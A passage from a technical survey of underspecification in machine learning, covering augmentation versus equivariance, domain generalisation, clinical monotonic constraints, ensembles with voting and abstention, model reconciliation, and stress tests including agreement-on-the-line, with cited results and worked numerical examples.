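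Augmentation and built-in symmetry can encode the same knowledge and still give different models. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) compared an equivariant network with an ordinary one trained on transformed copies of the data. On all but the smallest versions of the task, only the equivariant network reached the target error. The ordinary network caught up when its outputs were also averaged over every possible transformation of each test input. This averaging makes the output exactly invariant, because transforming the input only reorders the terms of the average.

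Theory suggests why a single model trained with augmentation may not be equivariant. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) note in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* that earlier work proved that the average of infinitely many networks trained with augmentation is exactly equivariant. That proof does not guarantee that an individual network, such as a certified model, is equivariant. For individual networks, *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows that adding a suitable penalty to augmentation draws training towards equivariant networks.

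Developers of large scientific models often choose augmentation anyway. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) explains that augmentation performs about as well in such systems, is simpler, and takes less compute to run. Augmentation may be enough when average accuracy is the goal, but a developer who needs the symmetry to hold for every input has to check it or average the model's outputs over the transformations.

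Augmentation can also make runs more alike. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan trained CIFAR-10 networks either without augmentation or with only 20% of the training data. Both changes lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with less data. Matching the accuracy matters because less accurate classifiers usually have more test-set noise.

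Jordan did not find out how augmentation reduces variance. Combining the predictions of many runs gave 91.2% accuracy without augmentation and 89.8% with augmentation and less data. The runs without augmentation seem to have shared fewer errors, so augmentation may reduce variance partly by leading more runs to make the same mistakes. However, the difference in the amount of data could explain some of the gap.

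*Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) later reported an even larger reduction in spread from a penalty. It tested the penalty with two training methods on two data sets, using three seeds for each combination. The spread fell in all four cases, with the largest fall in the standard deviation of accuracy being from 1.79 to 0.15 points. If the penalty had no effect and scores were normally distributed, a fall this large would occur in about 0.7% of such comparisons, and at least once in about 3% of sets of four. The reduction is probably real, but three seeds are too few to measure its size.

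### Augmentation aimed at one feature

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied which features developers should randomise. Some features that differ between hospitals or cameras help prediction everywhere, while others are related to the answer only by accident in the training data. In their linear analysis, models do badly in new domains when there are fewer training domains (such as hospitals) than features that vary between domains. Data from three hospitals, for example, are not enough to separate the effects of ten such features, however many images each hospital supplies.

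A targeted augmentation randomises only the accidental features. One of Gao and colleagues' tests used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which models look for tumours. Stain colour differs between hospitals and happens to be related to the diagnosis in the three training hospitals. Randomly varying the stain colour during training raised accuracy at a new hospital from 65.2% to 90.5% and reduced the reported variation between runs from 2.6 to 0.9 points. This evidence is unusually strong because it shows both higher average accuracy and less variation between runs.

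Randomising everything that differs between domains works less well. In photographs from 243 wildlife cameras, the background reveals the habitat, which helps to identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden. The researchers therefore pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded its species. This scored 36.5% at new cameras, compared with 33.3% for the best earlier method. Developers can use the technique only if they already know which features matter, such as the stain or the habitat.

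### Training across several environments

Methods for several environments try to find the accidental features automatically. The best-known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It divides a model into a part φ that extracts features and a classifier w that uses them, and then solves

minimise Σ R_e(w∘φ), subject to w being optimal for φ in every environment e,

where R_e is the error in environment e. Suppose ink marks match the diagnosis in 99% of cases at one clinic and 80% at another, while the lesion's appearance is equally informative at both. The best classifier would rely more on ink at the first clinic than at the second, so no single w is optimal at both and the condition rules the ink out. If the marks matched in 99% of cases at both clinics, IRM would have no reason to reject them.

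This approach has done poorly in controlled comparisons. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested nine methods on seven image datasets, hiding one domain at a time and training on the rest. They searched for settings in the same way for every method, training 45,900 networks in all. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains, average accuracy in the hidden domains was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM, and 67.2% for the best method.

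The selection rule explains part of this result. In one dataset of coloured digits, the relation between colour and label changes between domains. Ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the training domains. The scores rose to 58.5% and 70.2% when they used data from the hidden domain instead. IRM could produce better models, but validation on the training domains did not identify them. A constraint therefore needs a selection rule that does not favour models that violate it.

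Later work mostly supports the finding. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that researchers saw similar patterns on the WILDS data sets and in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM as weak in new domains, both in theory and in experiments.

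In the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of inputs such as video and sound, averaging the final results over three seeds. They conclude that specialised methods are only marginally better than ordinary training, but the advantage depended on the task. The best method scored 66.6% against 65.6% for ordinary training on sentiment analysis, and 78.2% against 69.9% on diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions.

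The method that came last on motor faults, at 69.1%, came first at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, with 64.9% against 59.8% for ordinary training. Developers therefore cannot choose a method by its ranking on another task. A model trained on the target conditions reached 99.9% on motor faults, far above the best of these methods, so collecting some data from deployment may help more than any of them.

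### Clinicians' expectations in a cancer model

Specialists can sometimes state directly how a model should behave. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted whether prostate-cancer patients would survive for ten years after treatment. They used 23 features from the records of 85,432 patients, and a model that adds up many small decision trees. An unconstrained model trained on about 68,000 patients sometimes predicted better average survival for a more advanced tumour, with everything else unchanged.

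Five clinicians completed a survey about how each feature should affect survival. The researchers used their answers and a further discussion with one specialist to choose nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival. They built these rules into training. The constrained and unconstrained models both had an AUC of 0.77 when trained on all the training data.

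The researchers also compared the two kinds of model at 18 smaller training-set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples at each size. The constraints improved performance with 100 or 200 patients and made no visible difference with larger samples. The two models' predictions grew more alike as the training set grew, but the difference levelled off above zero, so more data of the same kind did not make the unconstrained model match what the clinicians expected.

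This is good evidence that the constraints change behaviour without reducing held-out performance. It doesn't show that they make runs more consistent, because Vallon and colleagues measured the distance between constrained and unconstrained models, not between two constrained ones. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* doesn't settle this either, because all 78 of its scoring systems had monotonic constraints, with no unconstrained set for comparison.

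The prostate study also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its explanations for individual patients. Six clinicians compared charts of the most influential features for 216 patients and chose the constrained model in 47.7% of cases (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no better than chance. They were more likely to choose it when the two explanations differed more (p = 0.031). Asking clinicians for general rules in advance therefore looks more reliable than asking them to spot a bad model one patient at a time.

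### A search for distinct features

All these methods require someone to name a requirement or supply several environments. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad instead train a group of models that have to differ, and leave the choice among them until later. They look at each model's input gradient ∇f(x), which records how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. For every pair of models, they add the penalty

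cos²(∇fᵢ(x), ∇fⱼ(x)),

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles and 1 when they point along the same line.

The gradient of the two-feature model is (w₁, w₂), so the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a penalty of zero, while the pair (1, 0) and (½, ½) has a penalty of ½. No third model can be at right angles to both of the first two, so the search would find two distinct models. These need not be the two that a person would name, because (2, −1) and (⅓, ⅔) also fit the data perfectly and have a penalty of zero.

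On images, the models could satisfy this penalty by each relying on a few isolated pixels. A second penalty therefore keeps the gradients close to directions in which realistic images vary. To learn those directions, the researchers need unlabelled images, ideally of the kind expected in deployment. Training inputs may not be enough. In the two-feature example, they vary only along the line x₁ = x₂, so they can't be used to distinguish a change in one feature from a change in the other.

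Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures, two of digits, one of clothing and one of vehicles. All four pictures matched the label during training, but only one did in each test set. A model trained the ordinary way relied on the easiest picture, one of the two digits, and scored 99.8% when that picture matched the label and about 50%, or chance, when it didn't. With eight models and some fine-tuning, the best model for each test set scored 99.7%, 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%. Networks trained directly on each test condition did about as well, so the method had recovered nearly all the information that ordinary training ignored.

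They also retrained a linear classifier on fixed features from a Camelyon17 network. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy at the new hospital, with a spread of only 0.1 points across six seeds. Of 12 deliberately different classifiers trained on the same features, the best averaged 82.5%. A developer who looked only at the seeds would have concluded that the data left little choice of classifier.

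Both results assume that the developer can identify the best model. Accuracy on familiar data did not identify it, but a small labelled sample from the new hospital might. Accuracy on 1% of that hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on the rest.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the number of models that train successfully under these penalties could measure how underspecified a task is, but they have not validated this. Their own results are a reason for caution, because the method worked well with up to 24 models on collages that contain only four sources of information. The models split the pictures into ever smaller parts, so the count probably depends on how many independent ways the images can vary as well as on how many different behaviours matter.

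### Missing, wrong and soft requirements

A requirement restricts only the behavior it covers. The lesion classifier can be fully invariant to rotation and still rely on ink marks, because the marks rotate with the photograph. Monotonic constraints in a cancer model likewise do not restrict how it uses features that the clinicians left out of the constraints.

Imposing a wrong constraint on a model can be worse than imposing none. When Vallon and colleagues reversed their nine constraints, performance fell significantly below that of the unconstrained model at every training-set size. The held-out test could detect this mistake because it affected patients like those in the training data, but it would miss a wrong assumption that matters only in deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method for generalizing to new domains depends on an assumption of this kind, which developers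 cannot test in advance.

Building a symmetry into a model can also discard useful information. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that, if the loss respects the symmetry, gradient descent on an equivariant network takes the same steps regardless of how each training example is oriented. If orientation helps to predict the answer, the network cannot learn to use it. For example, a digit classifier that is invariant to half-turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

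Soft penalties also enforce the requirement only on average, over the inputs where developers calculate them. Let η be a model's average squared change in output under T on P. If M limits the density ratio between Q and P, as in the earlier bound on error, the average on Q is at most Mη. This bound does not cover inputs absent from P, so a model can have a penalty of zero in training and still violate the requirement on every image from a new camera. An invariant architecture satisfies the requirement on all inputs, including those absent from P.

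Low variance between runs is not evidence that the requirement was right. In the two-feature example, a developer who wrongly believes x₂ is irrelevant will get (1, 0) from every successful run. If only x₂ matters in deployment, they all fail in the same way. The developer could expose the mistake by changing x₂ alone and checking the output against the right answer, but not by training with more seeds.

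## Trials of ensembles, voting and abstention

Developers who do not know which requirement to impose can instead keep several of the models a pipeline returns and use them together. Averaging the models' outputs or taking a vote smooths out arbitrary differences between runs. Developers can also send inputs on which the models disagree to a person for review, or let the ensemble abstain from answering them.

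In the two-feature example, two runs ended with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, averaging many such runs gives roughly (½, ½), which is repeatable but not necessarily right. Flagging the disagreement is more useful here. If x₁ alone rises by one unit, the two runs' predictions rise by 0.7 and 0.2, and developers can see from the gap that the training data did not determine the answer.

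### Why separately trained models fail together

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. If two versions each fail independently in one of every 1,000 cases, they fail together in only one in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this estimate is too optimistic even if the teams never communicate.

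Let t(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. For a given x, two separately written versions both fail with probability t(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean(t)² + variance(t).

The first term is the probability that versions fail together under independence. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

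Retraining fits this model better than programming does, because independently drawn seeds satisfy its main assumption by design. Here t(x) is the share of runs that get x wrong. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, thought engineers were unlikely ever to estimate t(x) for new software, because it would take a great many versions. For small networks, developers can estimate it by retraining, as Jordan did with thousands of runs on CIFAR-10.

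The following table compares three imaginary pipelines for a yes-or-no question. A single run from any of them has an error of 1%.

| Outcome | 10% of inputs each defeat a tenth of runs | 2% of inputs each defeat half of runs | 1% of inputs defeat every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs fail together | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| A vote among five runs is wrong | 0.09% | 1% | 1% |
| Five runs agree on a wrong answer | 0.0001% | 0.06% | 1% |
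| Five runs disagree | 4.1% | 1.9% | 0% |

If each run fails on 1% of inputs and failures are independent, two runs fail together on 0.01% of inputs. If instead 2% of inputs each cause half of all runs to fail, two runs fail together 50 times as often. A vote then does no better than a single run, but abstention works well. The ensemble declines to answer in 1.9% of cases, and its undetected errors fall from 1% to 0.06%. If every run fails on the same 1% of inputs, no combination of runs helps.

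Adding members to a vote improves it only on inputs that most runs get right, and makes it more likely to be wrong on inputs that most runs get wrong. Almost two thirds of Jordan's networks misclassified one CIFAR-10 test image, so a large vote would also misclassify it unless the wrong answers were spread over several categories.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes dividing the gain from voting among programs written by language models by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. A vote among five programs achieves about 92% of the expected gain for the first pipeline in the table and none for the other two.

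Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of a program from human programmers and ran each on a million test cases. The versions clearly did not fail independently, but systems that took a vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some of these voting systems were still considerably less reliable than some single versions.

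### Deliberate diversity

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams write by different methods. If t_A and t_B are the failure probabilities under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = mean(t_A) × mean(t_B) + covariance(t_A, t_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Developers of neural networks can vary the architecture, the pretrained weights or the training data, or train ensemble members to rely on different features, as in *Predicting is not Understanding*.

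However, diversity does not always improve a vote. Suppose three groups of inputs each make up 1% of cases. Models from method A always fail on groups 1 and 2, those from B on groups 2 and 3, and those from C on groups 1 and 3, so each model has an error rate of 2%. A vote among one model of each kind fails on all three groups, because two of the three members are wrong each time. Its error rate is therefore 3%, compared with 2% for a vote among three models from method A. But flagging cases where the members disagree would catch all of the mixed ensemble's errors and none of those made by the three method A models, which never disagree.

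Littlewood and colleagues point out that even if methods A and B are very different, a program from A and one from B may fail together more often than two programs from A if B's programs are much less reliable.

### Deep ensembles and larger models

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of neural networks trained separately, usually on the same data with different seeds. According to *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised the method in 2017 by showing that it estimated uncertainty well and was more robust to distribution shift.

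For squared error, an identity shows exactly what averaging can gain. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, state it for two models f₁ and f₂ with average f̄:

MSE(f̄) = (MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂))/2 − D/4,

where MSE is the mean squared error and D is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. The identity holds for any set of inputs, including those from Q. Averaging therefore never does worse than the members do on average, and it helps most where they differ most. If the members make identical errors, D is zero and averaging gains nothing.

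In the random-feature theorem, the errors of models with different seeds are nearly orthogonal. If they were exactly orthogonal and equally large, averaging ten models would cut the squared error to a tenth. But the average would have its own error direction, and a small shift along it could still triple the remaining error. Real networks gain less from averaging because they share more errors, as the ResNet-50 classifiers did on ImageNet.

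A common criticism of deep ensembles is that one larger model can match them. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) provide some relevant evidence in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 networks on medical images and used 500 of them to compare two network sizes, 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights. On retinal scans, the larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and the share of images on which all 50 runs agreed by 9.9 points. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and unanimous agreement by 12.8 points. On the other three data sets, the larger network changed accuracy by less than one point and hardly changed overall agreement.

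A larger model can thus be both more accurate and more consistent between runs, which weakens the case for using an ensemble only for averaging. The study did not compare a large network with an ensemble that uses equal compute, or test either under distribution shift. Developers with a single model also can't use disagreement between ensemble members to flag doubtful inputs, so they have to rely on the model's own confidence.

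### Abstention in the medical study

The other 1,000 networks covered five data sets and four architectures, with 50 networks for each combination. Within each group of 50, only the starting weights of the final layer differed. The networks in the most consistent group, which classified blood cells, gave conflicting answers for 1.2% of images, compared with 50% in a group trained on breast ultrasound.

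Lockfisch and colleagues treat nearly all the networks in each group as equally valid because the confidence intervals for their accuracy overlap, which is a lenient criterion. Only 12% of the alternatives in one group were indistinguishable from the best network in a more sensitive test that compares two networks image by image. Some networks may therefore have been slightly worse, although using the best of 50 as the reference exaggerates the difference.

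The researchers then built ensembles of two, five and ten networks that answered only if every member agreed. They measured stability as the agreement between two single networks or between two ensembles of the same size. Stability was higher for ensembles of ten than for single networks in 18 of the 20 groups. For ResNet-50 on abdominal scans, for example, it rose from 95.9% to 97.5%. Both exceptions were on breast ultrasound, which had only 156 test images. The ensemble figures appear to count a case as lacking agreement when only one of the two ensembles answers, so direct contradictions were probably rarer than these figures imply.

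Accuracy on the answered cases also improved, but more cases went unanswered. An ensemble of all 50 networks from the ultrasound group above would have answered only half the images. Requiring unanimity leads to frequent abstention even on easy inputs. If each of ten members has a 1% chance of being wrong, the ensemble abstains about 10% of the time.

Lockfisch and colleagues suggest that a statistical test of agreement may suit deployment better than requiring unanimity. A simple test checks whether the members' votes split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Agreement by nine members out of ten passes at the 5% level, but agreement by five out of five does not (p = 0.06). Unanimity among five members is therefore fairly weak evidence that most other runs would give the same answer.

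On chest X-rays, the ensembles agreed more often than single networks did but kept making some of the same mistakes, and abstention cannot catch an error that all the members share. The test images came from the same data sets as the training images, so the study does not show how often the members would disagree on images from a new hospital.

Suppose 95% of training runs for the lesion classifier produce models that rely on ink marks, because ink is easy to detect. The chance that all five members of an ensemble rely on ink is then 77% (0.95⁵). At a clinic that draws no marks, such an ensemble would classify every malignant lesion as benign, with no disagreement among its members. An ensemble would need 59 members for a 95% chance of including at least one model that relies on the lesion itself. That one model would trigger abstention under a rule that requires unanimity, but a majority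 vote would still miss the cancers. A majority vote among the 100 copies of BERT would probably have relied on the word-overlap shortcut too, since even the best copy did little better than guessing where the shortcut fails.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* adds a check for cases where the members agree only narrowly. Its score is the distance of the average predicted probability from ½, minus the average change in the members' outputs when small random noise is added to the input. If the average probability is 0.60 and the outputs change by 0.12 on average, the score is −0.02, and a developer with a threshold of zero would send the case to an expert. In tests with fine-tuned language models, ensembles that used this score left far fewer wrong answers unreviewed than single models did, while sending moderately more cases to experts. The score still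 depends on the models' own behaviour, so it does not catch mistakes that the members share and make confidently.

### Changes in the training data

Averaging over seeds may do little to stabilize predictions when a developer retrains on new data. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied this with small networks that classify molecules and materials, using nine data sets of 304 to 4,658 training examples. They drew random resamples of each training set and trained one network on each resample. On average, two such networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases.

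The researchers then compared two kinds of ensemble, each made of five networks. In an ordinary deep ensemble, all five were trained on one resample with different starting weights. In bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, each was trained on its own resample. The researchers built each ensemble repeatedly from fresh resamples and measured the disagreement rate, or how often its predictions changed. Deep ensembles changed this rate by at most 0.6 points on eight of the nine data sets and reduced it by 4.6 points on the ninth. Bagging reduced it by 40% to 54% on every data set without losing accuracy. Both took five times the computation of a single network.

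The members of a deep ensemble are all trained on the same resample, so averaging them doesn't remove the effects of that resample's peculiarities. Bagging also averages over resamples. If predictions vary between resamples with standard deviation σ, the average over five resamples has a standard deviation of σ/√5, which is 55% lower. Disagreement should fall by roughly the same proportion, and the observed reductions are close to that.

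This also means that the test favours bagging. All the resamples came from one fixed training set, so bagging averaged away exactly the variation that the test measured. The gain might be smaller if a laboratory collected a completely new set of molecules, because every member of a bagged ensemble would depend on that set and bagging could not average over the choice of molecules.

Lockfisch and colleagues advise against resampling for deep networks because it takes a lot of compute and each resample leaves out some of the data, which could matter for rare conditions. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The two recommendations are compatible if developers choose the method that fits their purpose. They can use different seeds to address variation between repeated runs on the same data, and bagging to address sensitivity to which examples the data happened to include.

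Prastalo and Jablonka also propose a method that needs less compute. It trains two networks together on different resamples and penalizes differences between their predictions. This reduced disagreement by a median of 45% relative to bagging with two networks, using the same compute, but lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points compared with a single network. The penalty strength that suited the small networks cut a pretrained image classifier's accuracy by 26 points, so the researchers had to weaken the penalty.

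Even one extra training run can help flag predictions that are likely to change on retraining. When Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test cases by how much two networks disagreed, the top 30% contained 48% to 83% of the predictions that changed. With ten networks, the top 10% contained 25% to 60% of the changes, somewhat more than the 21% to 47% captured by ranking cases by a single network's own uncertainty. Prastalo and Jablonka note that a stable model can still be wrong, and that stability under distribution shift must be measured separately.

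### Reconciliation and anchoring

Some researchers try to remove disagreement by correcting the models. Roth and colleagues argue that two models cannot both be right where they differ. Suppose one model's predicted risk exceeds another's by at least ε for everyone in some group. The group's true rate can't match both models' average predictions, so at least one average is wrong by ε/2 or more. Shifting that model's predictions by its average error lowers its mean squared error in the group by at least ε²/4, or 0.01 when ε = 0.2. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and by then no large group with that much disagreement remains.

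Haghighat and colleagues turned this into a practical procedure. It finds the two models that disagree most on validation data and identifies the cases where one predicts clearly higher risk than the other. The labels show which model is worse on those cases. The procedure then moves that model's predictions partly towards the labels and partly towards the ensemble's average. It keeps the correction only if the model's error on those cases falls by a set amount, and applies it to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction.

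With 25 models for each of four data sets, the procedure removed between 90.5% and 99.8% of the disagreement. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% relative to simple averaging. A measure of the gap between predictions and the outcomes of similar validation cases improved by only 1.3% to 5.1%, much less than agreement did. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that reconciliation does not address a bias that all the models share, and they add a separate step that corrects each model against the outcomes of similar cases.

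Reconciliation also interferes with flagging, because once developers have edited the models to agree, the models' agreement is no longer evidence about what the data determine. Developers should therefore keep the original outputs, at least for inputs from a new source. The corrections depend on labelled cases from P and may be wrong on Q.

Eaton and colleagues leave the models alone and ask when separately trained ones must agree. Rearranging their identity gives

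D = 2 × (MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 × MSE(f̄)).

If averaging two models would hardly reduce the error, the models must already be close. They apply this to stacking, which fits a linear regression to the outputs of k separately trained models. Let R_k be the expected error with k models. For two independently built stacks, the expected squared difference is at most

4 × (R_k − R_2k).

Suppose that doubling the number of models from 10 to 20 lowers the mean squared error from 0.100 to 0.099. The expected squared difference between the predictions of two stacks of ten is then at most four times that improvement, or 0.004, which means they typically differ by about 0.06. Developers can estimate both errors on held-out data and keep doubling the number of models until the improvement is small enough. The bound holds even if the models are inaccurate, and Eaton and colleagues prove that the factor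 of 4 cannot be improved in general.

A similar bound applies to neural networks, because the average of two networks of size n is a network of size 2n. If two trained networks are both nearly the best possible at size n, and doubling the size would barely reduce the error, they make similar predictions. The first condition is hard to meet because it requires a search over all architectures of that size, and ordinary training may stop well short of the best network.

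These guarantees cover only average disagreement on P. Models that agree perfectly there, as in the two-feature example, can still differ on Q.

### Certifying an ensemble

For certification, an ensemble counts as a single model, so the developer has to fix the weights of every member, the rule that combines their outputs and any threshold for abstaining, and then test the whole ensemble. Running five members takes about five times the computation of running one, which may be too slow for a vehicle or too expensive for a large language model.

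Two ensembles from the same pipeline may still disagree. Suppose that one patient's predicted probability of disease is normally distributed over all possible runs, with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Two single runs fall on opposite sides of 0.5 about 49% of the time, compared with 44% for two ensembles of five and 4% for two ensembles of 100. Small ensembles therefore do little to reduce disagreement in close cases, which are the ones most affected by the choice of seed.

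The aviation industry was also cautious about diverse software. Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340, but according to Littlewood and colleagues, their certification did not rely on it. The industry's guidelines allowed a manufacturer to claim credit for diversity only if it demonstrated the specific benefit. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

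Developers can reduce the compute needed to run an ensemble by training a single model to imitate it. That model comes from a new training run with its own seed, so they have to test it separately, and they can't use it to see where the ensemble's members disagreed.

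## Stress tests as evidence about unseen conditions

An ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share, but a stress test can if developers know what to look for. D'Amour and colleagues treat each stress test as a check on a contract, an explicit statement of how a model should behave, and they distinguish three kinds of test.

### Subgroups, shifted data and matched inputs

A stratified test reports results separately for each subgroup. A skin-condition classifier, for example, might be required to keep its accuracy for every skin type within five percentage points of its overall accuracy. Developers can run the test on the ordinary held-out cases, but results for small groups are imprecise. D'Amour and colleagues had 109 test cases for skin type V. At 70% accuracy, a group of that size has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the test could easily miss a five-point shortfall.

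They also checked whether accuracy within each skin type varied between seeds by more than sampling noise would explain, by randomly shuffling the skin-type labels among the cases. For type IV, only about 3% of shuffles produced a spread as large as the one observed. But they ran this check on four skin types, and chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time.

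A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way. A retinal model's contract might require an AUC above 0.9 on images from an unfamiliar camera. Developers need labels for the new images, which can be expensive, but a modest number may do. In the retinal experiment, 287 images from the new camera were enough to show that AUC varied more between seeds on that camera than on 3,712 images from familiar cameras (p = 0.007).

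A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched inputs. D'Amour and colleagues gave their sentence-similarity models triples such as "a doctor is walking", "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". A model should score the first sentence as equally similar to the other two. The test needs no human ratings of the sentences because it checks only the difference between two outputs. When a model fails, developers also know which change caused the failure.

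Some stress tests check that a model's output changes when it should. A lesion classifier should give the same answer after developers erase the ink from a photograph, but it should switch to benign if they replace a malignant lesion with healthy skin and leave the ink. Developers need both tests, because a model that calls every photograph benign passes the first.

### Rank correlations across 100 language models

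Developers would need fewer tests if models that did well on one usually did well on the others. D'Amour and colleagues checked whether their 100 BERT models for natural language inference did. They used HANS and 11 tests from another suite. Most of those 11 alter ordinary examples, for instance by introducing spelling errors or adding the phrase "and true is true".

Most of the rank correlations were weak. Those between HANS and the other tests ranged from −0.1 to 0.2, even though two of the other tests also concern word overlap. The negation and word-overlap tests, which both add a meaningless phrase, had correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 with each other. The correlation between results on two genres of text was 0.8 for the spelling-error tests but only 0.3 for the tests with sentences of mismatched length.

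If scores are roughly normal, a rank correlation of 0.1 between two tests means that the model that does better on one test, out of a pair, also does better on the other about 53% of the time. At 0.5, the figure is 67%. Each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, or more if models from the same pretraining run behave alike.

Held-out accuracy was not much more informative. Its rank correlation was about 0.4 with the spelling-error tests, 0.33 with one of the length tests and below 0.2 with the rest. Similarly, among the ResNet-50 image classifiers, none of the correlations between different corruptions was clearly different from zero. Among the 30 larger pretrained image models, clean accuracy did help predict accuracy on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.71).

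Every model can pass both tests even if their rankings on the two are weakly correlated, as long as the pass marks are low enough. The weak correlation matters when some runs pass and others fail, because passing one test is then little evidence of how a run will do on the other.

### Accuracy on the line

Other researchers have found that held-out accuracy predicts shifted accuracy extremely well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its held-out accuracy, after applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to both. The points fell close to a straight line:

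Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + b.

For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line but not off it. The fit was also close for images with added fog (99.0%) and for satellite photographs from later years (98.4%).

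Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise when a linear classifier separates two round clouds of points in d dimensions. Suppose a shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and the spread within each cloud by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. The line then has slope a = α/γ and intercept b = 0, and deviations from it shrink in proportion to 1/√d. If a new camera doubles the spread, the slope is ½. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy drops to 84.1% and one with 84.1% to 69.1%, so their order stays the same.

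This result assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. The pattern can break if an adversary knows the models, as in the random-feature theorem, or if noise does not match the natural variation in the data. When noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained 93% of the variation if the noise had the same correlations as the images, but only 44% if the noise was equal in all directions.

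### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Developers need labelled data from Q to fit the line to accuracy, but with such data they can measure accuracy on Q directly. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* how to estimate the line without those labels. They took pairs of neural networks and measured how often the two networks in each pair gave the same answer, on P and separately on Q. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed one too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Developers can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to convert held-out accuracy on P into an estimate of accuracy on Q.

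For a network with 95% accuracy on the original test set, the agreement line predicts 88.6% accuracy on a newly collected set of CIFAR-10 images, while the line fitted to accuracy predicts 87.9%. Average errors were at most two percentage points on data sets where the pattern held. The table below gives the share of variation (R²) that each line explained.

| Shifted data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
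|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

A poor fit for agreement is a useful warning because it tends to occur with a poor fit for accuracy. The agreement line would predict about 76% accuracy on the tissue slides for any model with 95% held-out accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that the actual accuracy of such models ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

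The method also depends on how developers vary the networks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that networks fine-tuned from CLIP, a pretrained image and text model, showed the pattern across data sets when their final layers started from different random weights. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared agreement with other ways of predicting accuracy on shifted data. It found that current methods fail when subgroup proportions change and a misleading feature is strongly related to the answer, which is when developers most need a warning.

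### Counterexamples

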